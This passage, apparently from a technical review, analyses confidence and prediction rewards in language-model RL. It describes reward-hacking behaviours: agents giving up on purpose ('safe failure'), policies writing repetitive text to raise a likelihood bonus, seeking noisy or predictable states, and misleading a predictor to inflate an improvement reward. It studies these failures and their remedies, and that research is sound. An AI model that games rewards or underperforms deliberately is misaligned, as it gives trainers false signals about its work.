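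These two results conflict less than they appear to. The prompt in the toy task told the model that it could give the invalid answer with zero confidence if it was unsure, so the model didn't have to discover the hack itself. The HotpotQA test questions all kept both relevant paragraphs, so testing on them would not have detected a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing. As with the verifier flaw that Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited, a stronger model or a longer run might find a hack that these small models missed.

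### Safe failure

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, report a more troubling result, because RLCR itself lowered accuracy. They trained agents to search Wikipedia before answering, using three small models and testing each on three datasets. Compared with a reward for correctness, RLCR lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases. The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, were among the worst:

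| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 |
| Correctness + ⅓ × Brier | 44.5% | 0.31 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 |

They blame a loophole they call "safe failure". Under RLCR, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

This is consistent with the theorem, since an attempt that reports its true chance q of being right still earns q² on average, which is more than the 0 for giving up. But that part of the theorem covers only attempts with accurate confidence, and these agents started out overconfident. After ordinary training, the 3-billion-parameter search agent reported an average confidence of 95% on a set of questions that it got wrong. An attempt with chance q and reported confidence p earns 2pq − p² on average, which is negative whenever p is more than twice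 q. If the agent has a 40% chance of being right and reports 0.95, its expected reward is about −0.14, so giving up is an improvement. Reporting 0.4 would be better still, but the agent may learn to give up before it learns to lower its confidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the training update that raises accuracy can conflict with the one that improves calibration. This happens if a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Reinforcing right answers then favors confident responses, which raises average confidence when it needs to fall. A reward can therefore be difficult to train on even if its optimum is correct.

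Xuan and colleagues' remedy, the margin-separated reward, pays

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − p)²) for a right answer and −β₂p² for a wrong one.

Every right answer then earns at least 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the reward simplifies to y + β(2py − p²), which is β times the RLCR reward plus y, a term that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. With β = 1, the overconfident agent from the example would have an expected reward of 0.26 for trying, so it would no longer do better by giving up.

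This reward is similar to the weighted Brier reward. With β = ½, it is exactly 1.5 times the reward in the third row of the table, which also separates right answers from wrong ones. It is proper only if the two β values are equal. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.67.

In the table, the margin seems to worsen calibration considerably, but part of RLCR's low calibration error may come from questions the model stopped trying to answer. In the toy task, the model that never gave a valid answer had a calibration error of 0.00, so calibration error is a poor way to compare models that differ this much in accuracy. It is also unclear why RLCR did so much harm here, when Tan and colleagues saw almost none on HotpotQA questions with a model of the same family and size.

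### Erring high or low

Two non-hackable rewards can have the same optimum but penalize mistakes around it differently. Tan and colleagues arrange such rewards on a spectrum. Rewards at the overconfident end penalize overconfidence less than equally large underconfidence, and rewards at the underconfident end do the reverse. In terms of the quizzes, the overconfident end puts most of its weight on lenient ones, and the underconfident end puts more on those that penalize mistakes heavily.

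The table shows the expected loss from a misreport when the true chance is 0.7. "Overconfidence-4" is one of the paper's more lenient rewards, and the equal-weight reward is either p or p + ln(1 − p).

| Reward | Reports 0.5 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all quizzes | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The trained models broadly followed the spectrum. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with the correctness reward, by 18 points with a reward close to it, and by 2 points with RLCR. A reward near the other end left the model underconfident by 4 points. But the equal-weight reward, at the far end, gave almost no bias.

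Moving towards the underconfident end may also lower accuracy. On DeepMath, the equal-weight reward brought accuracy down to 33% on easy problems and 29% on hard ones, about 20 and 13 points below correctness-only training, although the model had no incentive to fail. One possible explanation is that its incentive to succeed was weak. If the model's chance on a problem is 10%, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the expected reward under the correctness reward, about 0.002 under RLCR, and about 0.001 under the equal-weight reward. The model would then gain little from improving on the problems where it has most to learn. The same reward lowered accuracy by less than one point on BigMath, so the weak incentive can't be the whole explanation.

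### Giving up on purpose

Some trainers want a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Tan and colleagues show how to build a reward whose shares turn negative at a chosen confidence. With the Brier score, this means lowering the bonus for a right answer. If the bonus is 0.7, an honest attempt with chance q of being right earns q² − 0.3q on average, so the model does better by declining when q is below 0.3. The shares turn negative at 0.15, so a trainer who set the bonus by looking only at the shares would get a model that declined more often than intended.

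A simpler method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA and got 62.1% accuracy but a calibration error of 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. This reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above one half. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to decline hard questions may also stop exploring them.

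For the modified HotpotQA questions that come with no relevant paragraphs, the grader marks "not enough information" as wrong, though many readers would prefer that reply to a guess. Tan and colleagues do not say whether a model should give that reply with full confidence or give its best guess with a confidence near zero. The trainer has to decide this when choosing how to grade the reply, because no scoring rule can distinguish a justified refusal from a deliberate failure if the grader marks both as wrong.

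## Paying for accuracy, surprise or improvement

In the experiments on stated confidence, the policy forecast whether its own answer was correct. Some trainers give the forecasting to a separate predictor. The policy produces data, such as a robot's next camera image or a paragraph of text, and the predictor either forecasts the data or uses them to forecast something else. The policy's reward depends on how well the predictor does. The policy can't misreport the forecast, because the predictor makes it, but it can often choose what the predictor has to forecast.

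### Three rewards for one coin

Suppose the policy can bend a coin to set the probability q that it lands heads, and a predictor states a probability p before each toss. The predictor's expected score is G(q) − D(p, q), the honest-score curve minus the misreporting penalty. After enough tosses, the predictor learns the bias and the penalty shrinks to almost zero. A policy rewarded with the predictor's score then gets about G(q). Under the Brier rule, G(q) is −q(1 − q), so the policy does best by making the coin always land the same way. An agent rewarded for predicting its own next observation similarly has an incentive to seek out places where nothing happens.

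Suppose a coin lands heads with probability q and the policy's reward is the predictor's squared error. Once the predictor has learned q, the expected reward is q(1 − q) per toss. This is highest for a fair coin, at 0.25 per toss, and more training does not reduce it.

Under the improvement reward, the predictor forecasts twice, stating p₀ before it reads a message from the policy and p₁ afterwards. Both forecasts concern the same coin, so G(q) cancels, and the expected reward is

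D(p₀, q) − D(p₁, q).

Under the Brier rule, the expected reward for improvement is (p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)², where p₀ and p₁ are the forecasts before and after the message and q is the coin's true probability of heads. The reward is positive only if the message brings the forecast closer to q, so a predictable coin doesn't raise it by itself.

The table compares some strategies when the predictor's forecasts account for the policy's usual behavior and the policy's messages are true. The score and error are for the forecast made after the message.

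| What the policy does | Score | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses a fair coin | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always uses a coin with q = 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always uses a two-headed coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks q = 0.9 or q = 0.1 at random and reveals which | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Picks a two-headed or two-tailed coin at random and reveals which | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The 0.16 is how much the radar improved the weather forecaster's score. If nature had picked the coin, the policy would have earned that amount by finding something out. In the last row, the policy earns even more by creating uncertainty and then clearing it up. The improvement reward therefore favors informative messages only if the policy can't make the baseline forecast p₀ worse, whether by misleading the predictor or by making the event harder to guess.

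### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error makes sense when the task itself rarely gives a reward. An agent that earns a point only for reaching the end of a maze may never earn one by wandering at random. Researchers therefore add a curiosity bonus for prediction errors, which tend to be larger in places the agent hasn't seen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this bonus to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber and notes that its weakness in random environments soon became clear.

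In the best-known demonstration, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with the bonus, rather than game points, as their only reward. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, the bonus can favor good play because hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, while losing returns the agent to a wall it has seen many times.

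They then tested a thought experiment about a television that shows unpredictable images. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

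The expected error is −G(q) + D(p, q), and learning removes only the second term. The agent earns a bonus for a new corridor only until the model has learned it, but it keeps earning one for the television because even a perfect model can't predict the next channel. Under the logarithmic rule, the remaining error is the entropy of the transition, as Burda and colleagues point out.

In a second paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. To avoid rewarding the others, earlier researchers had proposed rewarding the model's improvement after a new observation. The average improvement on pure noise is zero once the model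 has learned how the noise is distributed. However, measuring improvement took a lot of computation and was hard to scale.

Burda and colleagues instead trained the predictor to reproduce the output of a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each observation into a list of numbers. The right answer is always the same for a given observation, so the entropy term is zero. With this bonus and the game's own points, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents had made slow progress.

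The method did not fully solve the television problem. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and the random-network bonus was highest when it was watching. One plausible reason is that fresh noise always produces images unlike those in the predictor's training data, so the predictor's error stays high even though the target is learnable in principle.

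In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to rewarding improvement and measured it with less computation. One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large an error the previous version of the first would have made. The reward is that predicted error minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches a noisy television, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. In noisy environments, their agents explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses.

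They also prove, under assumptions that include a simple form of noise, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero exactly when that gain is zero. Because this is only a lower bound, a small gain could still earn a large reward, even though they describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The agent may also be able to influence the baseline. If the model forgets rooms that the agent hasn't visited for a while, the agent could be rewarded repeatedly for the same improvement by staying away and coming back.

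### Text that is easy to predict

A language model trained on a predictor's score can raise that score by writing text that is easy to predict. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* while trying to fix a different problem. They trained small models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in a reply. The program doesn't check whether the reply answers the user's request, and models trained on its checks wrote short replies with little content.

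To protect the content, they tried adding a bonus for replies that a frozen copy of the original model gave high probability, given the request alone. Each reply that met at least one instruction earned a bonus of one tenth of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The results for Qwen3-1.7B follow. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Instructions met | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
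|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's verdict | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verdict and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Verdict and bonus within a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The rise in log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68 means that the frozen model gave a typical token a probability of about 51%, up from 22%. The policy achieved this by repeating itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its replies fell from 71% to 18%. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so they raise the score in the same way as the two-headed coin. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, but that doesn't prevent this, because the policy writes the text being predicted.

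The program's verdict alone had already reduced quality to 2.16, so the bonus doesn't explain the whole fall. The bonus mainly replaced short, empty replies with long, repetitive ones.

Yoon and colleagues solved this by no longer maximizing likelihood. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the added instructions and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, set a lower and an upper limit. A reply whose likelihood is between the limits earns a fixed bonus, one below them earns only the program's verdict, and one above them earns nothing. Quality then stayed at its original level, although the model met fewer instructions than when trained on the verdict alone. Without the upper limit, replies grew longer and quality fell to 3.51. A poor reply can still earn the bonus if its likelihood is within the limits, but the reward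 does not keep rising as the text becomes more predictable.

### Paying for the change in a forecast

Economists developed the improvement reward for groups of forecasters. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes market scoring rules, in which a sponsor posts an initial forecast p₀ and anyone may replace the current forecast. Each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

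Suppose the sponsor starts at 0.5 for a router repair, three traders move the forecast to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the repair works. The four Brier scores are −0.25, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.01, so the traders receive 0.16, −0.07 and 0.15. The sum is 0.24, which is also the last score minus the first. Each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total telescopes:

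[S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y)] + [S(p₂, y) − S(p₁, y)] + … + [S(p_T, y) − S(p_{T−1}, y)] = S(p_T, y) − S(p₀, y).

The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. If the first forecast is 0.5, the cost can't exceed 0.25 under the Brier rule or 0.69 under the logarithmic rule. A trader who reports once can't change the forecast before hers, so reporting honestly is still her best strategy when that forecast's score is subtracted from her own. Hanson notes that she can also guarantee a payment of zero by leaving the current forecast unchanged.

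### Sabotaging the baseline

The argument for honesty changes when the same party sends more than one message. Suppose the support assistant writes two messages about a repair that has a 0.8 chance of working. The predictor starts at 0.5 and adopts whatever probability each message states. After each message, the assistant's reward is the improvement in the predictor's Brier score.

| Forecast after each message | First reward | Second reward | Total |
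|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, then 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, then 0.8 | −0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

(The rewards are averages over the two possible outcomes.)

If the assistant receives both rewards, it gains nothing by first misleading the predictor and then correcting it. The sum telescopes, so misleading the predictor lowers the first reward by exactly as much as it raises the second. If the trainer rewards only the second message, sabotage earns 0.36, four times as much as staying silent and then telling the truth. Replacing negative rewards with zero to reduce noise also stops the sum from telescoping. Sabotage would then earn 0.52 on average, compared with 0.17 for honesty.

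*Designing Informative Securities* (2012) gives the total payment to a trader who reports repeatedly as the sum of her separate score differences. This sum doesn't telescope if someone else reports in between. If another forecaster trusts the saboteur's false 0.2 and moves to 0.1, he loses 0.13 on average. When the saboteur then corrects the forecast to 0.8, her average total is 0.22, instead of the 0.09 she would have earned without him. The extra 0.13 comes from his loss, so the sponsor's cost stays the same.

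Traders can also profit by influencing the outcome they bet on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyzes two traders, Alice and Bob, whose votes affect that outcome. When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops short of the most extreme price so that he can profit by joining her. In one example with a quadratic rule, she moves the price to 0.75, then Bob moves it to 1 and votes the same way she did. The sponsor pays both for a forecast they made come true, as with the last coin in the table.

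### Thoughts before the next token

*RLP* rewards a thought for raising the log-probability of the next token above a baseline computed without the thought. The thought doesn't seem able to increase this reward by changing the token, which comes from existing text, or by lowering the baseline, which doesn't depend on the thought.

The paper proves that this reward, averaged over the tokens that could follow, equals the reduction in cross-entropy (the expected logarithmic loss). The entropy of the text is the same with and without the thought, so it cancels, leaving an expected reward of D(p̄, q) − D(p, q), where p̄ is the baseline's forecast, p is the forecast made with the thought, and q is the true distribution. A random serial number in the text resembles the noisy television, but no thought can get a positive expected reward for predicting it if the baseline already gives each possible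 number its true probability.

The same model, with the same parameters, writes the thought and makes the prediction. The baseline is a slowly updated copy of that model. After each training step, each baseline parameter becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value, so the baseline needs about 700 steps to move halfway to a new set of values. According to the paper, a frozen baseline would fall too far behind the model, while one that matched it exactly would push the reward toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies. The paper presents the lag as a protection against reward hacking.

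The lag probably matters less than that. *RLP* samples several thoughts at each position and reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The baseline's log-probability is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels. The model therefore gains nothing from a worse baseline, and using the plain logarithmic score as the reward would produce the same updates. That score is safe here because the policy can't choose the outcome.

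The thoughts also improved scores on tests that the reward did not use. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary further pretraining on the same tokens.

### Reasoning that adds nothing

A likelihood reward can be safe from manipulation and still teach the model nothing about reasoning. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a scorer that reads both the context and the policy's reasoning. The policy wrote its reasoning from the context alone, so the reasoning adds no information about the next word. If the scorer makes perfect use of the context, all reasoning, including gibberish, earns the same reward, and the average training signal for the reasoning is zero.

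They prove a similar result for rewards that depend only on the final answer. If the policy can predict the word directly from the context, it can earn the highest possible reward whatever reasoning it writes before the answer.

*RLP* could still help because real language models use context far from perfectly. For example, a mathematics problem determines its own answer, but a model may need to write out the steps before it can predict that answer. The first theorem matters more as the predictor improves, or on text where thinking would do little to improve its predictions.

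In BOW, the frozen scorer receives only the reasoning, so anything that helps it predict the next word has to appear there. Shen and colleagues prove that, in this setup, maximizing the logarithmic score of a calibrated scorer maximizes the information that the reasoning carries about the next word. The reasoning doesn't have to be insightful, because a policy that copied out the context would give the scorer everything it needed to make the prediction.

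In training, they rewarded the probability of the correct word, not its logarithm. This is the improper rule that gives a meteorologist p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry, and it favors false certainty. In their example, a sentence about a hospital worker could continue with "nurse" or "doctor". If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, reasoning that makes the scorer certain of "nurse" gets an average reward of 0.70, while reasoning that leads it to the true probabilities gets 0.58. The researchers saw reasoning narrow to a few candidate words during training. They added a penalty of 0.1 times the total difference between the scorer's probabilities with the reasoning and with the context. In the example, this lowers the reward for false certainty to 0.64, which is still above 0.58.

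The penalty still seems to have helped. Human evaluators found that the full method produced broader reasoning, while the version without the penalty was more likely to name a specific answer. The effect on general ability was small. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method averaged 70.8% over ten reasoning benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for a simplified version of the *RLP* reward and 69.7% for the untrained model.

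### Scoring a text through its reader

The same approach can train a model to write useful text for people. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A reader uses the paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithmic score of that forecast. The model therefore does best when its paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities.

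This relies on the stated assumption that, given the question, the answer doesn't depend on the paragraph. That holds for the trivia questions used in training, so the writer can't raise G(q) by changing the answer. It wouldn't hold for advice about a router, where the assistant could again earn a high score by predicting failure and leaving out the crucial setting.

The reader was an auxiliary predictor made of two fine-tuned language models. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other assigned each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. If a misleading paragraph led the second model to assign 0.9 to each of two rival answers, its reward would be ln 0.9 = −0.11 if either was right, while an honest paragraph that led to an even split would get −0.69. The researchers therefore subtracted more than one point for each unit by which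 the total differed from 1, which makes the rule strictly proper again. In the example, this lowers the misleading paragraph's reward to below −0.9.

The writer could still exploit errors in how the artificial reader interprets text. To limit this, Band and colleagues penalized divergence from the model they started with. They also tested the paragraphs on human readers, whose forecasts had similar or better accuracy and were better calibrated than forecasts based on text from a model trained for factual accuracy, so the writer evidently hadn't just learned to exploit the artificial reader's errors. However, a paragraph earns nothing for claims that the question doesn't test, so the writer has no direct reason to be careful about claims that nobody is likely to ask about.

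### An exactly computed target

In some simulated tasks, trainers can replace the learned predictor with a calculation. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained agents that gather evidence and decide when to answer. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has ruled out two of four cups, the cylinder is under each of the other two with probability one half. The simulator specifies how the hidden answer produces the evidence, so trainers can compute these probabilities exactly after every step.

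A reward for correct answers would also reward lucky guesses, and a judge given the cylinder's location might reward lucky beliefs. The exact probabilities depend only on the evidence, so in the example, lifting another cup scores about 0, while naming either cup scores −7.4 even if the guess is right. This reward involves no reader or judge that the agent could fool. Each action is also compared only with other actions after the same evidence, so the agent gains nothing by steering toward situations that are easy to judge.

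Before each action, the agent writes down which answers it still considers possible. The main reward depends on how the action compares with the choice of a teacher that has the exact probabilities, not on this written statement. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points over nine combinations of model and benchmark. Training with a judge that was given the hidden answer raised accuracy by 7.9 points, while GRPO with a reward for correct answers lowered it by 1.0.

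The researchers also tried scoring the stated beliefs, using one of the three models and fewer training samples. The table shows that model's accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| What the reward scores | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Actions | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Actions and beliefs | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Beliefs | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

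Scoring beliefs alone did not help, although that run also omitted a rule that kept bad actions from being reinforced. The untrained models' main problem was that they ignored their own beliefs, and a reward for accurate beliefs gives an agent no incentive to act on them. When the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models had just listed several possible answers, they still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training on actions, that range fell to 0.1% to 2.2%.

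The gains carried over to RoboQuest, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for which no exact probabilities were available. But training still requires tasks where a program can list every possible hidden answer and work out what each would imply. Sin and colleagues could do this for games, but a support company could not do it for its customers' routers.

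## How the training algorithm changes a proper reward

Propriety is defined by expected reward, but a training algorithm repeatedly samples a few responses and updates the policy from their rewards. If the average update doesn't point towards higher expected reward, training can lead a policy away from honest reports even under a strictly proper rule.

### Comparing four responses

Many of the experiments described so far used GRPO or a variant of it. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, set out its steps:

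1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each one receives a reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
3. It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the response's advantage.
4. It makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. A cap limits how far one batch can move the policy.

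Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes the objective. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the division only rescales the update for a prompt with a fixed distribution of rewards and a large group. But the scale matters when a reward has more than one part.

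Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds a side reward of 0.1 times a style score. On a hard question, all four responses are wrong, with style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Response | Total reward | Minus the average | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage if A were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.02 | −1.41 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.59 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.59 |
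| D | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.41 | −0.55 |

Response D is wrong but slightly better written, and its advantage of 1.41 is nearly as large as the 1.73 that A would get if it were the only correct answer. Style would hardly matter in that case, because D's advantage would exceed B's by only about 0.05.

A smaller coefficient doesn't help. If every response earns the same main reward C, the total reward is C + λs, where s is the style score and λ is its coefficient. The average is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσ, where s̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the style scores. The advantage is therefore

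λ(s − s̄) / λσ = (s − s̄) / σ.

The coefficient cancels, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 would leave D's advantage at 1.41. The coefficient matters only if λσ is close to the tiny constant, or if something else in the reward varies by a similar amount.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derived the same cancellation for a different reward. They trained a small model by majority voting, with a bonus of up to 0.05 based on how the model's uncertainty varied during its reasoning. When all the responses in a group agreed, the bonus's coefficient approximately cancelled. The bonus still raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, so an amplified side reward isn't always harmful. But if the small differences are mostly noise, the division makes the update noisier, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for prompts whose rewards vary little.

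### Agents that retreat to where nothing happens

In philosophy, the dark-room problem is the question of why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't stay in a dark room forever. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports language-model agents that did something similar to staying in the dark room. The study included 74 training arms, and Wang registered predictions before the runs finished.

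The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to finish a task and received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Before each step took effect, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and which objects it would see. A program checked the prediction, and the agent received an additional reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step.

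These rewards telescope, like the payments to traders in a prediction market. Their total over an episode is between −0.1 and 0.1, while the reward for finishing the task is 10. Despite the small total, all eleven runs that kept the telescoping reward under standard normalization, with no other safeguard, collapsed. These runs covered three model sizes, three coefficients and three group sizes.

In ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The two larger models improved faster than usual at first, then declined. A collapsed copy of the smallest model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy copy, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy copy, so it would have scored better on a check of rule-following.

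Agents trained with the prediction reward also nearly always failed in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They succeeded 1.0% of the time in the easy version and 0.5% in the hard one, compared with 60.4% and 29.2% without the reward. In a third, synthetic environment, agents without the reward already performed at about the random level, so the reward could not lower their success much.

Early in ALFWorld training, all four attempts at a task often failed and earned the same task reward. The updates then depended on small differences in prediction reward and on a small penalty for invalid moves. The penalty alone can't explain the collapse, because agents that didn't collapse had it too. As agents moved towards predictable situations, they failed more often, which gave the prediction reward more influence. The share of groups in which every attempt failed eventually reached 100% in the two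 runs where Wang recorded it.

The limit on the episode total did not keep the update small, because Wang's software pooled up to 200 steps from the four attempts and divided by the spread of their individual rewards. In failed groups, this produced advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not consistently change the advantages, and all three runs collapsed.

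The following results are for the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run per row.

| Training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction rewards | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction rewards, ignoring groups that failed every attempt | 40.7% |
| Task and prediction rewards, without the division | 52.9% |
| Task reward only, without the division | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Results with other algorithms also suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapse. PPO and RLOO, which don't do this, avoided collapse with the same reward, and so did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. GiGPO, which adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides within groups, collapsed.

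### Incentive or optimizer?

The agents' total reward fell when they collapsed, whereas in reward hacking it rises. An agent that succeeds 43% of the time earns about 4.3 per episode from the task. A collapsed agent loses nearly all of that and gains at most 0.2 in prediction reward. The collapse therefore wasn't reward hacking, because the update was no longer moving the agents toward higher expected reward.

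The incentive to seek predictable outcomes still seems to have determined where the agents ended up. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied as much from step to step but that the agent could not influence. Success in training checks fell to 23%, compared with 49.5% in the ordinary run, but never settled at zero. The division amplified both rewards, but the agent could learn to control only the prediction reward. Without the division, a weak incentive towards predictability did no obvious damage, though these experiments provide little evidence about a stronger one.

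Wang also removed prediction from the reward and taught it by ordinary supervised learning, with the correct description of each next observation as the target. Success averaged 59.5% over three runs, compared with 44.1% for the task reward alone. Placebo targets worked at least as well, so this improvement doesn't show that learning to predict the world makes better agents. With descriptions shuffled between steps, two runs reached 81.4% and 67.9%, compared with 68.6% and 57.9% for correct descriptions with the same random seeds. A run with random words as targets reached 87.1%, while extra updates without these targets gave 48.6%. The gain apparently came from the added training on unfamiliar text, regardless of its content.

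That method wasn't reliable either. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on correct descriptions ended with a success rate of zero, while the third reached 85.0%. In WebShop, one run finished three points above the ordinary result and another 14 points below it.

All the models in the main comparisons came from one family and had at most 8 billion parameters. Most variants had only one run, and healthy runs of the 4-billion-parameter model could differ by as much as 17 points between seeds, so the smaller differences in the table above could come from seed variation alone. The falls to almost zero are much larger than this variation. The algebra doesn't depend on model size, but larger models might collapse at different times or in different ways.

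### When the outcome is random

The division can also distort a reward with only one part. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast random yes-or-no outcomes using the logarithmic rule. Their first experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own probability of "yes". A minimal model chose a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. Standard GRPO pushed each forecast to 0.99 if the category's true probability was above one half and to 0.01 if it was below.

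They then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The table shows both sets of results.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
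| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether each forecast is above or below 0.5. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the divisor depends on that outcome. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and a policy gives forecasts of 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72. The table shows the forecast of 0.72 under the Brier score.

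| Outcome | Probability | Score minus the group's average | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | 0.012 | 1.25 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.028 | −1.27 |
| Average | | about 0 | 0.49 |

Before the division, the forecast of 0.72 loses more than twice as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, which offsets the higher probability of being right. The division makes the gain and the loss nearly equal, so the more likely outcome has the larger effect on average.

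The same thing happens under every smooth, strictly proper rule if the forecasts in a group are close together. When the event happens, a slightly higher report p raises the score at a rate of (1 − p)G″(p), where G is the honest-score curve. When it doesn't happen, the score falls at a rate of pG″(p). Averaging over both outcomes gives

q(1 − p)G″(p) − (1 − q)pG″(p) = (q − p)G″(p),

which pushes p towards q. But the standard deviation of the scores is proportional to the same two rates, so the division removes them and leaves only

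q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If q is above one half, this is positive for any current forecast, so forecasts keep rising towards certainty. Bereket and Leskovec derived approximate weights for each outcome and calculated a similar bias for the Brier score. They expected other strictly proper rules to show the same bias but did not prove it.

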